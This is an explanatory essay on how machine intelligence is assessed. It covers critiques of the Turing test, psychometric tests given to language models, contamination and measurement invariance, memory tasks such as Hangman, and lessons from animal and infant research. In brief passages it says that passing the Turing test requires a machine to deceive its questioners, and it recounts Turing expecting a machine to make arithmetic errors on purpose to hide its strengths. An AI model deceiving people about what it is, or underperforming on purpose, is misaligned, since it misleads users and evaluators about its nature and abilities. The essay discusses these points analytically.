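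In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) uses physical limits on storage to calculate how long a conversation a table of stored replies could cover. He assumes speech at 200 words a minute and 5 bits of information per word, or about 17 bits a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A store as big as the universe, holding one bit in every Planck volume (a unit of space vastly smaller than an atom), could cover only 37 seconds of conversation. Making the universe ten times wider would add only 0.6 seconds. The limit falls to 27 seconds if signals cannot cross the store faster than light. For a store one mile in radius that holds a terabit per cubic centimetre, it is under six seconds, or fewer than 20 words. A typed conversation could last longer because people type more slowly than they talk, but the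 limit in words would be the same.

Block had foreseen this objection and replied that his machine only needs to be logically possible. He was arguing against the claim that intelligence *is* the capacity to reply sensibly, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. People can also reject a definition without having a better one, as they could if a definition of life turned out to include paper clips.

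Someone who sees a real machine pass can rule out Block's lookup table, because a table that large could not physically exist. Shieber grants that Block is right in principle but adds the condition that the machine must reply sensibly without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Any machine that can exist and that passes a test of reasonable length meets this condition, so the judge doesn't need to look inside the machine to check.

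The judge still has to rule out the possibility that the machine passed by luck. Shieber compares questioning a machine to throwing darts at random to find out how much of a board is red. If a machine can handle at most half of all possible exchanges, the chance that it will handle more than three-quarters of 100 random ones is about 1 in 500. For 1,000 exchanges, it is about 1 in 10²⁷. But real interrogators don't choose their questions at random. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, which covers only part of the range of possible exchanges. Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and leaves open whether there is some other sound argument against the test.

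Today's models are certainly not Block's machine. LLaMa-3.1-405B consists of 405 billion numbers, or about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. By Shieber's formula, a table that size could cover a conversation of eight or nine words. The model must therefore produce its replies by more general means, though these could still be a mixture of real methods, memorised passages and shallow tricks. Block thought a small table combined with tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people. McDermott replied in 2013 that no such program had come close, and that building one that did would mean solving the hard problems of language and reasoning.

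McDermott also doubts that the table would be mindless. He argues that if scientists had a working computer model of a person's mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table of everything it would say. Anyone who credited the model with thoughts would then have to credit the table with them too. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami objects to Block's argument on other grounds. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, he argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Still, McDermott admits that almost everyone who hears Block's argument agrees with it.

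### Behaviour and understanding

Block rules out one way of producing sensible replies, but in 1980 the philosopher John Searle went much further and argued that no program could understand anything merely by running. He imagined himself in a room, receiving slips of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has an English rule book that tells him which symbols to send back, and the rules are so good that people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle says that he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese, and that a computer wouldn't either, because it also only follows rules for handling symbols.

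A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. Shieber thinks the argument assumes on faith that mere symbol manipulation can't amount to intelligence, a claim he finds "too woolly to argue against".

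Much of this dispute is about whether intelligent behavior is only a sign of intelligence or is all there is to it. Shieber illustrates the difference with a cold and fluency in Italian. A boy can fake a cold by coughing, because a cough is only a symptom of the infection. Nobody can fake fluency through an hour of conversation in Italian, because being fluent just means speaking the language well. Searle and Block think intelligence is like the cold, while the test's defenders think it is like fluency.

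Turing had answered a similar doubt 30 years before Searle. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, taken strictly, this standard makes it impossible to know that anyone else thinks, since nobody can be another person. He said people avoid the problem through "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He added that examiners already use conversation to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it parrot-fashion. In his example, an examiner asks a sonnet's writer whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The writer answers that it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one.

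However, the polite convention that other people think is based on more than conversation. People also know that others have brains, bodies and childhoods like their own, and they have no such evidence for a machine. Turing's better argument is that an examiner can expose rote learning by asking follow-up questions, but this works only if the questions are new. His own questions about the sonnet are almost certainly in the training text of every large model by now.

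### A test of being human

Turing saw that the game is unfair to machines. He wrote that a man pretending to be a computer would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Similarly, the machine has to hide whatever it does better than people. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after 30 seconds the witness answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing expected a machine to make such mistakes on purpose.

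French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, agrees with Turing that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but objects that the test detects only the human kind of intelligence. He imagines an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there decide to certify that a thing can fly if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, bats and hummingbirds all fail this test.

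French thought that only something that had lived a human life could pass, because interrogators can ask what he called subcognitive questions. These reveal the unconscious associations that people build up through experience. For instance, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". An interrogator could measure a group of people's recognition times the day before the test, give both witnesses the same task, and pick as the human the one whose times are closer to the group's average. The interrogator could also ask how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" for a child's teddy bear. Most people find the cereal name awful and the bear's name sweet, even if they don't know why. French argued that banning such questions wouldn't help, because ordinary questions draw on the same associations.

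*Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001) showed that a computer could get some of these associations from text. Turney counted how often words beginning with "Flu" appeared near other words on about 350 million web pages, then converted the counts into ratings from 1 to 10 using a method he had fixed in advance. "Flugly" scored 1 for a glamorous actress, 2 for an accountant in a comedy and 10 for a teddy bear. French had ranked them in the same order and seemed to agree that the answers were human-like. The evidence is weak, since Turney designed each query himself and the actress's score depended on a single web page, but it undermines the assumption that associations can only come from having a body and a childhood.

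Language models have since learned from far more text, and they have passed the test with ordinary interrogators. But those interrogators had no survey of human answers to compare with, as they would under French's stricter method. That method might still identify machines, since Zhang and colleagues' classifiers distinguished machines' word associations from people's better than human judges did. French and Block could also both be right. If a test rewards human-like associations, a thinking machine that lacks them may fail, and an unthinking one that has them may pass.

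### A single verdict

French also objected that the test doesn't allow for degrees of intelligence. A dog is more intelligent than a sparrow and less intelligent than an eight-year-old child, but all three would fail. A pass also doesn't show which abilities a machine has. Interrogators seldom ask about knowledge or reasoning, so a machine could pass whether it was excellent or terrible at mathematics.

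Passing the test also requires deception. A machine that admits it is a machine will fail, however intelligent it is. Misleading a wary questioner for a long time would take some skill at predicting what people think, but that is only one of the abilities involved in intelligence.

### What an interrogator can do that a benchmark can't

The case for keeping the test is that an interrogator can raise any subject, follow up a suspicious answer and look for weak points. By contrast, once a benchmark's tasks are public, developers can train a model on them or on similar ones. Rahimov and colleagues argue that the interrogator's advantages are worth keeping and that the usual experiments waste them.

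Researchers tested one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two versions of the Turing test. In the simple version, participants chatted with one partner for two minutes and said whether it was a person or an AI. In the enhanced version, participants first had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, then talked to a person and the model side by side for five minutes. Both the tester and the human witness earned a bonus if the tester was right.

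| Instructions to the model | Simple version: correct verdicts | Enhanced version: correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| Told to pose as a person | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

The groups were small, but the gaps are larger than chance would usually produce, though they are harder to interpret. The partner in the simple version was always the AI, so anyone inclined to answer "AI" would have scored well. Rahimov and colleagues also changed several conditions at once, so it is unclear whether the extra time, the second chat or the money helped. And the model has about 1 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion for the LLaMa model that passed a five-minute, two-chat test in Jones and Bergen's study. Still, the experiment shows that one machine can pass an easy version of the test and fail a harder one, which is a good reason to state the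 conditions along with any claim of a pass.

### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Nature* that behaviour had already settled the matter. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer yes to their own question. (The linguist, Leon Bergen, is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests.) They maintain that Turing would have accepted current systems as intelligent, but they don't rely on his test alone. As Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises the argument, they judge machines as people judge one another, by evidence that becomes more and more demanding:

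- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold medals in olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues held that the best language models had reached the first two levels, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third. The Navier–Stokes work that OpenAI disclosed in September is the kind of achievement the third level describes. Chen and colleagues also consider many features of human thought unnecessary for general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their call for fair comparisons, free of "anthropocentric biases".

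Several levels of evidence are better than one verdict, and wide-ranging success is much harder to fake than small talk. But the argument still relies on inferring intelligence from behaviour, so Searle would reject it outright, and Block would want to know how the systems produce their answers. The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so a person who wins a mathematics olympiad can almost always learn to use an unfamiliar ticket machine. We can't assume the same of an AI system that excels at mathematics, so its other abilities have to be tested separately.

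The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from general intelligence to AGI. The distinction matters because a system could have general intelligence in the broad sense, thinking about a wide range of subjects, but fall too far short of people on some of them to be AGI as this field usually defines it. The blogger objects more to the question itself.

Olympiad medals are also weak evidence of the flexible competence that Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus ask for, because competitors can train on decades of past problems. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 are more relevant. They support Chen and colleagues at least partly, although the score depended heavily on the harness.

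### Can the test be repaired?

The simplest way to fix the test is to make the games longer. Rahimov and colleagues cite an experiment by Temtsin and colleagues with no time limit, where interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. In another experiment, with sessions of about seven minutes, interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten. Both experiments used older models. ChatGPT 5.2 did well in the Finnish games, which also had no time limit, so more time doesn't guarantee detection.

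In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Under the bet's rules, three judges interview one machine and three people for two hours each. The machine has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human, and also do well when the judges rank all four candidates by how human they seem. Jones and Bergen's games lasted only 5 or 15 minutes, so their results don't decide the bet.

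Expert judges would be harder to fool, but someone who knows the habits of chatbots may catch a machine by its punctuation, which has nothing to do with thinking. French's problem gets worse as judges get better at spotting small differences from people, because the test becomes more a test of being human. Experts who set hard problems in their own fields would learn more about the machine's abilities. Rahimov and colleagues suggest something like this, with specialists as human witnesses and tasks that involve programming, images, speech and eventually the physical world.

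Other researchers would drop the imitation. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), French wanted computers that interact with people instead of imitating them. In January 2026, the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed the Turing-AGI Test. The candidate gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software, and a judge designs several days of work for it. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. The candidate passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

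In Ng's test, the machine has no reason to hide its strengths or pretend to have had a childhood, and because the judge invents the work afterwards, the tasks can't be known in advance as they can with a benchmark. Several days of training and feedback would also show whether the machine can learn on the job, which a short chat can't. But the test would measure only the machine's level of ability. It wouldn't answer Turing's original question of whether machines can think, since a machine could do a job well without thinking in Searle's sense. A single job would also be poor evidence of generality, so judges would have to set many kinds of work and compare each result with a skilled person's.

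## Does a psychological test measure the same thing in a machine as in a person?

An IQ test has two advantages over the Turing test. It gives a score instead of a pass or fail, and it doesn't require the machine to pretend to be human. In February 2011, just after IBM's program Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to let their systems take an IQ test. Experts on human intelligence would write a new set of tests for the computer and work out its IQ.

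Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that a far simpler program than Watson had already passed some IQ tests in 2003. The program was a third-year student project with about 960 lines of code and a word list, and it beat the human average of 100 on some tests. It could handle only two kinds of question. It filled in a missing letter or number in a series, such as 7, 10, 13, 16, by trying a few standard patterns, and it found a prefix or suffix that completes several words. On all other questions, it got the marks that random guessing would earn on average.

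A person who gets 100 on an IQ test can also follow a story or plan a trip, but this program could do nothing else. Detterman's experts could easily have written questions it would fail. But Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that a test made up of tasks machines can't yet do would resemble the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. It would distinguish people from current machines but wouldn't necessarily measure intelligence, and its writers would have to revise it as machines improved.

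### How a human test earns its meaning

An IQ score describes a person's position in a human population. If X is someone's raw score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation in a reference group of people, then

IQ = 100 + 15 × (X − μ) / σ.

A score of 115 is one standard deviation above the mean, higher than about 84% of people's scores. The formula that produces this score can rescale any measurement, including shoe size, so other evidence has to show that the raw score reflects reasoning.

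*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) describes how psychologists gather that evidence. They define the construct, write items that should reflect it, and try them on a sample of the people the test is for, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. If answers to items meant for the same trait don't correlate, they revise the items and retest them. They also check whether the scores fit what else they know about people. For example, people with a diagnosis of depression should score high on a test of negative emotion. This process can take decades of experiments, as it did to show that working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, is distinct from short-term memory.

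Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports a conclusion about the construct, meaning the trait or ability the test is meant to measure. A human test has construct validity because of evidence about people, and most of that evidence is missing when a model takes the test.

The IQ formula can produce a score for a model, but the norms come from people, so the score doesn't compare the model with other machines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say there is no average machine, because programmers can build whatever they like, including a machine that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones. Sühr and colleagues add that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals, and that researchers disagree about whether a model counts as an individual or a population.

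Correlations between tests may not carry over either. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports results for 39 models on two classic memory tests. In both, the model sees a value that keeps changing, and it has to give the first value in one test and the latest in the other. If models had a single memory capacity, those that did well on one test should have done well on the other, but the scores didn't correlate.

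A model's test scores may also be unrelated to its behaviour outside the test. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for people. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and were sometimes negatively correlated with it.

Human tests also leave out whatever nearly everyone can do. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, point out that employers look for differences between candidates because they can assume all adults have certain basic abilities. The American bar exam, for example, doesn't need to check whether candidates make up court cases, because hardly any law graduate would. GPT-4's result on the exam got a lot of publicity, and a US judge has since sanctioned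 three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had invented, as Sühr and colleagues recount.

### Equal ability, unequal scores

To compare people and models on a test, researchers need measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues use a definition that William Meredith published in 1993, which in slightly different symbols is

F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ).

Here X is the score, θ is the ability, g is the group (person or machine), and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that people and machines of equal ability have the same distribution of scores, and therefore the same expected score. One group may still have higher average ability than the other. A mathematics test in English would violate invariance for English and French speakers, because a French speaker could score lower than an English speaker who is equally good at mathematics.

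Nobody can observe θ directly, so researchers fit a statistical model to the answers of each group and compare the results. A common choice for right-or-wrong questions is the two-parameter item response model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

An item's difficulty, b, is the level of ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of success. Its discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Invariance requires each item to have the same a and b for people and machines.

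Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data, breaks this condition. Suppose a person and a model both have ability 0, the human average, and take a test of five items with a = 1. The model has memorised the answer to the hardest item.

| Difficulty of the item (b) | Person's chance of success | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
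| −1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Expected number correct | 2.50 | 3.38 |

An examiner who doesn't know about the leak will infer from the score of 3.38 that the model's ability is about 1.06. If human abilities have a standard deviation of 1, the person has an IQ of 100 and the model appears to have an IQ of 116. In a 50-item test with the same spread of difficulties, a single leaked item would add only about 1.5 IQ points. But if the ten hardest items had leaked, the model would again gain 16 points, so a longer test doesn't reduce the error when the same share of it has leaked.

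Prunty and colleagues think that human cognitive tests are especially vulnerable, since they tend to be short and are probably in the training data already. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 AI benchmarks, found that 38.2% reused material from human exams or other existing sources. It also describes a problem with such exams that would remain even if nothing had leaked. The AIME, a mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score therefore wouldn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

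A lack of invariance can also put the model at a disadvantage. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required answers in a set format, so a model that knows the answer can still lose marks for getting the format wrong.

### Digit span

In the digit-span test, a person hears or briefly sees a list of digits and repeats it. Adults manage about seven digits on average, or five if they have to say them backwards. The test measures how much a person can hold in mind, because the digits are gone by the time the person answers.

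de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave the test to six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. All six repeated lists of 50 digits almost perfectly. On backward lists, the smaller models began to make more mistakes after 15 to 20 digits.

That forward span would be extraordinary for a person, but the digits are still in the model's input when it answers, and it can look back at any of them. A person who kept the list on a sheet of paper could also "recall" 50 digits. The forward test therefore measures storage in a person and copying in a model. The backward test also requires the model to reverse the digits, but they are still in its input.

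However, a model can have trouble using information that is still in its input. In the N-back task, people see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. They do worse as N rises, and they are easily fooled when the matching letter is one place too early or too late. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) found the same pattern in 15 models. With N = 2, the models wrongly reported a match for 79% of these near misses and 4% of other non-matching letters.

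Gong then looked inside the models to find out why. When a model missed a true match, the parts that mattered most for the task had usually found the right letter. When a model mistook a near miss for a match, a simple classifier could still nearly always tell from the model's internal activity that the letter was in the wrong place. Making the models focus more sharply on the right letter barely helped, but blurring the identity of the other letters improved performance in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. So the models had the information, but other letters interfered when they used it. Psychologists usually explain people's near-miss errors in a similar way, as a failure to pick out the right item from its competitors. The N-back task may therefore measure resistance to interference in both people and these models, although it doesn't measure how much a model can store. The models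 were fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and had to answer without reasoning first.

### A memory test for both

A test that makes the same demand on a person and a language model has to involve something that is never in the model's input. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without saying it. They then asked about each of the ten numbers in 200 separate conversations, with one question per conversation. Anyone who picks a number in each conversation and answers honestly would say yes to exactly one of the ten possible questions, so the ten rates of "yes" should add up to about 1. For most of the models, the total was close to 0. These models denied every number, apparently because any particular guess was likely to be wrong. A few models had a total near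 1, but this doesn't prove that they had picked a number, since a model that always says yes to 7 and no to the rest would get the same result.

Hangman similarly requires the host to keep a word secret while answering guesses about its letters. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) proved that a model with access only to the visible conversation can't do this reliably. Suppose the player has uncovered "_a_e" and guesses K when the secret word could still be "lake" or "game". The right answer is yes for "lake" and no for "game", but the conversation is identical in both cases, so the model has the same chance of saying yes. It therefore can't be sure to answer correctly either way unless the conversation already reveals the word.

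Some models reason in hidden text before they reply, and could choose a word there, but ordinary chat software discards that text after each turn. Baldelli and colleagues tested what happens when a model can keep either that text or short private notes. After four turns they copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked the model for its word, and in the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the clues. The model succeeded if it hadn't revealed its word earlier, confirmed that word when asked, and rejected the other candidates. The table gives the percentage of 50 games in which the model succeeded.

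| Model | Visible conversation only | Hidden reasoning kept | Private notes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 98 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 |

Huang and colleagues would not count the notes as the model's own memory. They call such aids a bypass and compare them to calculators, which haven't stopped schools from testing arithmetic. But private memory helps people play Hangman well, so it seems fair to let a system have some too when testing whether it does as well as a person. The notes are still a different mechanism from human memory, so they don't show that the system remembers as people do.

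Hangman can show whether a system has a private store, but not how large the store is. To make digit span comparable to the human test, an examiner would have to delete the digits from the model's input before asking for them. A model that couldn't take notes would then recall nothing, and one with plenty of room for notes would write down the whole list. Its span would depend on how much room the harness allowed, and would match the typical human span of about seven digits only if someone had set the limit there.

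### What happened when researchers checked

If a human test measures the same traits in models as in people, the models' answers to its items should correlate in the same pattern as people's. Researchers have mostly checked this with questionnaires about personality and attitudes. Sühr and colleagues examined an item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, which should reflect open-mindedness. Open-mindedness accounted for about 36% of the variation in answers among 470 people, but only about 6% across 100 runs of GPT-4. The comparison is weak because asking one model 100 times is different from asking many people once. Sühr and colleagues also had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

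A larger study by Meyer and colleagues, described in *GYROval* (2026), compared 56 models with two large samples of people on 29 questionnaires. Many questionnaires include reversed items, so that an outgoing person would agree with "I am talkative" and disagree with "I am quiet". Average scores on the two kinds of item were negatively correlated in people (−0.69 to −0.82) but positively correlated in models (0.61 to 0.81), so models that agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite. Response habits of this sort accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% in people.

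A model with this habit can easily score like an average person. If it answers 4 out of 5 to everything, the reversed items count as 2, and its score is 3, which is near the human average on the main personality traits. Its answers may also look reliable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models' answers were consistent by the usual statistic but didn't fit the human pattern of traits at all. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) therefore examines which dimensions distinguish models from one another, instead of assuming the human ones.

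The wording of a test also affects models' scores more than it should. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) compared models' scores in English with those in seven other languages and found differences of 5% to 20.2% in 43 of 112 categories. Human surveys aren't perfect either. *GYROval* notes that a well-known index of social values lacks invariance across countries, and that its creator considers strict invariance an excessive demand. A questionnaire that works slightly differently in two countries can still be useful, but if respondents give the same answer to opposite statements, we learn almost nothing about the trait.

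These results don't transfer directly to tests of ability, because a tendency to agree doesn't help a model solve a number series, and whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who gives it. It is less certain how far a correct answer supports a broader conclusion, and most benchmark developers provide little evidence on that. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the articles gave some evidence of construct validity, 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Of the articles that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a definition that other researchers would dispute. These percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately. A benchmark's label can also be wrong. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues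 (2026) found that accuracy on a popular test of social bias ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests.

### Is it a category error?

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, argues that applying human intelligence tests to models is a category error, like testing a radar system's vision with an optician's chart. Reddy tested models with questions based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard classification of human abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues also used for their AGI score. Each answer received two scores, one for whether it exactly matched the expected answer and one for whether another AI model judged it correct. The two scores barely correlated (0.175), and Reddy concluded that human frameworks are incompatible with language models.

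Reddy's evidence is poor. The abstract puts exact-match accuracy on factual knowledge near zero and, in the next sentence, at 100% for every model. The results also put it at 100%, while the AI judge's scores range from 25% to 62%. But Reddy's example shows the opposite pattern. A model answers that the capital of France is Paris, adds some detail, and fails the exact match but passes with the judge. Under the printed instructions, the judge gives 1.0 to both correct and incorrect answers, though this may only be a misprint. Reddy lists nine models, but one appears twice and the results cover eight. One of the eight has an IQ of 121 by one formula and 81 by another.

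Even clean data wouldn't support the conclusion. Reddy compared two ways of marking models' answers and did not compare models with people, so a disagreement between the two sets of marks probably comes from the marking. Reddy also calculates that eight models would almost never get perfect scores on 50 questions by chance. That calculation treats each answer as a coin toss, but models could also get perfect scores because they know the answers or because the marking program is faulty.

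The argument may still be right about mechanism, since models don't store or forget things as people do. But comparing levels of performance doesn't require a shared mechanism. An optician's chart is useless for testing radar, but we can still ask whether a radar operator or a lookout with binoculars will detect an approaching aircraft first. Sühr and colleagues make a more careful case, comparing a human test given to a model to a heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number although the robot has no pulse. But they accept that human tests can reveal something about models' capabilities, and they think researchers can check each test for invariance, meaning whether it measures the same thing in models as in people.

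### What a human test can still show

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wanted tests that would work for people, animals and machines, and that would calculate each item's difficulty mathematically instead of from human results. But the 960-line program also did slightly better than people on an early test of this kind, so defining difficulty precisely didn't solve the problem. They conceded that some human IQ tests were much better than anything AI researchers had produced by then.

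An imperfect human test can also be useful for finding weaknesses. A high score may come from leaked answers or a narrow trick, but neither would explain a low score on something most people find easy. In a card-sorting test that de Langis and colleagues adapted for models, the player is told "right" or "wrong" after each attempt and has to work out the sorting rule, which changes without warning. Adults typically pick up a new rule in about two tries and get 70–80% of the cards right. The six models tested got between 27% and 44% right, and they got worse as the test went on. In another test, the player has to respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore the letters around it. When the surrounding letters point to the wrong response, people are right about 93–96% of the time and the models about 40–60%.

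It is hard to tell from a low score alone why a model failed. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models may have had trouble finding the middle of the string rather than ignoring the other letters, and only further control conditions could distinguish the two explanations. They also tested older open models and didn't let them reason before answering, because the human versions of these tests require quick responses. The results are therefore weak evidence about a 2026 system that can reason at length. Still, the card test would have been informative for anyone planning to use one of those six models for work in which the rules change, whether or not it measures what psychologists call cognitive flexibility.

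## How can a test tell real ability from a trick, and inability from a bad test?

A model can fail a card-sorting test because it can't adapt to a new rule, or because of something incidental about the test. Researchers who study animals and infants have faced this problem for more than a century, since they can't assume that the minds they test work like an adult human's. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks AI researchers should borrow their methods. People often call language models alien intelligences. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a talk from December 2025, Mitchell takes up the psychologist Michael Frank's point that developmental psychologists have long studied another kind, human children.

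### Clever Hans and Morgan's canon

In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans was famous for answering questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and identify the composer of a piece of music. Some observers suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans also answered correctly when the trainer was away, and an official inquiry found his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Pfungst concluded that questioners' expressions changed slightly when the taps reached the right number, and that Hans took this as the sign to stop. The questioners did this unintentionally, and Pfungst couldn't hide the change in his own expression from Hans even when he tried.

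Pfungst exposed Hans by finding conditions in which a horse doing arithmetic would give different answers from a horse reading faces. Harder sums would not have exposed the trick as long as the questioner knew the answers.

The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had proposed a rule for such cases in 1894. Under this rule, known as Morgan's canon, researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it equally well. He later allowed the higher explanation if there was independent evidence that the animal had the higher faculty. The canon is harder to apply to language models, because it isn't obvious which explanation is the lower one. Most people would find it harder to memorise the answers to thousands of exam questions than to learn the subject. For a model, memorising may be easier, so memorisation is one of the first explanations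 to rule out, even though it would be far-fetched for a person.

Too much suspicion leads to the opposite error of refusing to recognise humanlike abilities in animals that have them, which the primatologist Frans de Waal called anthropodenial. A test that suits only humans makes this error easy. In the mirror test, for example, researchers mark an animal and see whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal that recognises itself but doesn't mind the mark will fail.

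### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a test-taker does on a particular occasion, from competence, the underlying ability. For example, English speakers occasionally say "swimmed" even though they know the right form. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics in the 1960s. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected it, especially when the machine fails.

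Babies have poor control of their hands, so dropping a favourite toy doesn't show that they know nothing about gravity. Psychologists so designed a test that needed only their eyes. In puppet shows where some objects rested on a surface and others floated without support, babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. They apparently expected unsupported things to fall.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but they may have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Researchers can test an excuse for a failure by removing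 the supposed obstacle and checking whether performance improves.

Firestone applies this to image recognition, where machines have made odd mistakes, such as labelling a meaningless pattern a crossword puzzle. A person would probably call it a pattern, but the machine had to choose from a fixed list of labels. In an experiment Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou published in 2019, people looked at such images and guessed which label a machine had given them. They picked the machine's label far more often than chance. Firestone recommends giving machines humanlike limits, giving people machine-like limits, or adapting the task to each.

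### Two biases against machines

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) criticize researchers for seldom asking whether a model failed because of the test, though they readily ask whether it succeeded by a trick. They define a machine's competence as its computational capacity to meet a task's standard under fair testing conditions, and they describe two biases that lead researchers to underrate that competence.

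Researchers show a bias called auxiliary oversight when they overlook causes of failure unrelated to the ability they are testing. For example, the test may require an extra skill. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing whether models are sensitive to grammar. They asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and also checked which sentence the models treated as more probable. The probabilities often revealed more grammatical sensitivity than the answers did, because answering also requires a model to make explicit judgements about sentences.

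A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Millière and Rathkopf gave an experimental model a sentence to complete: someone made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but had to get larger jars because the (blank) were too big. The model ranked "jars" higher when it could run only a few internal steps, and "glow sticks", the correct answer, higher when it could run more. Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. Small networks trained on a form of addition sometimes develop a general method but still give wrong answers because answers they memorised earlier interfere with it.

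Unequal preparation can also make a model seem to lack an ability it has. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

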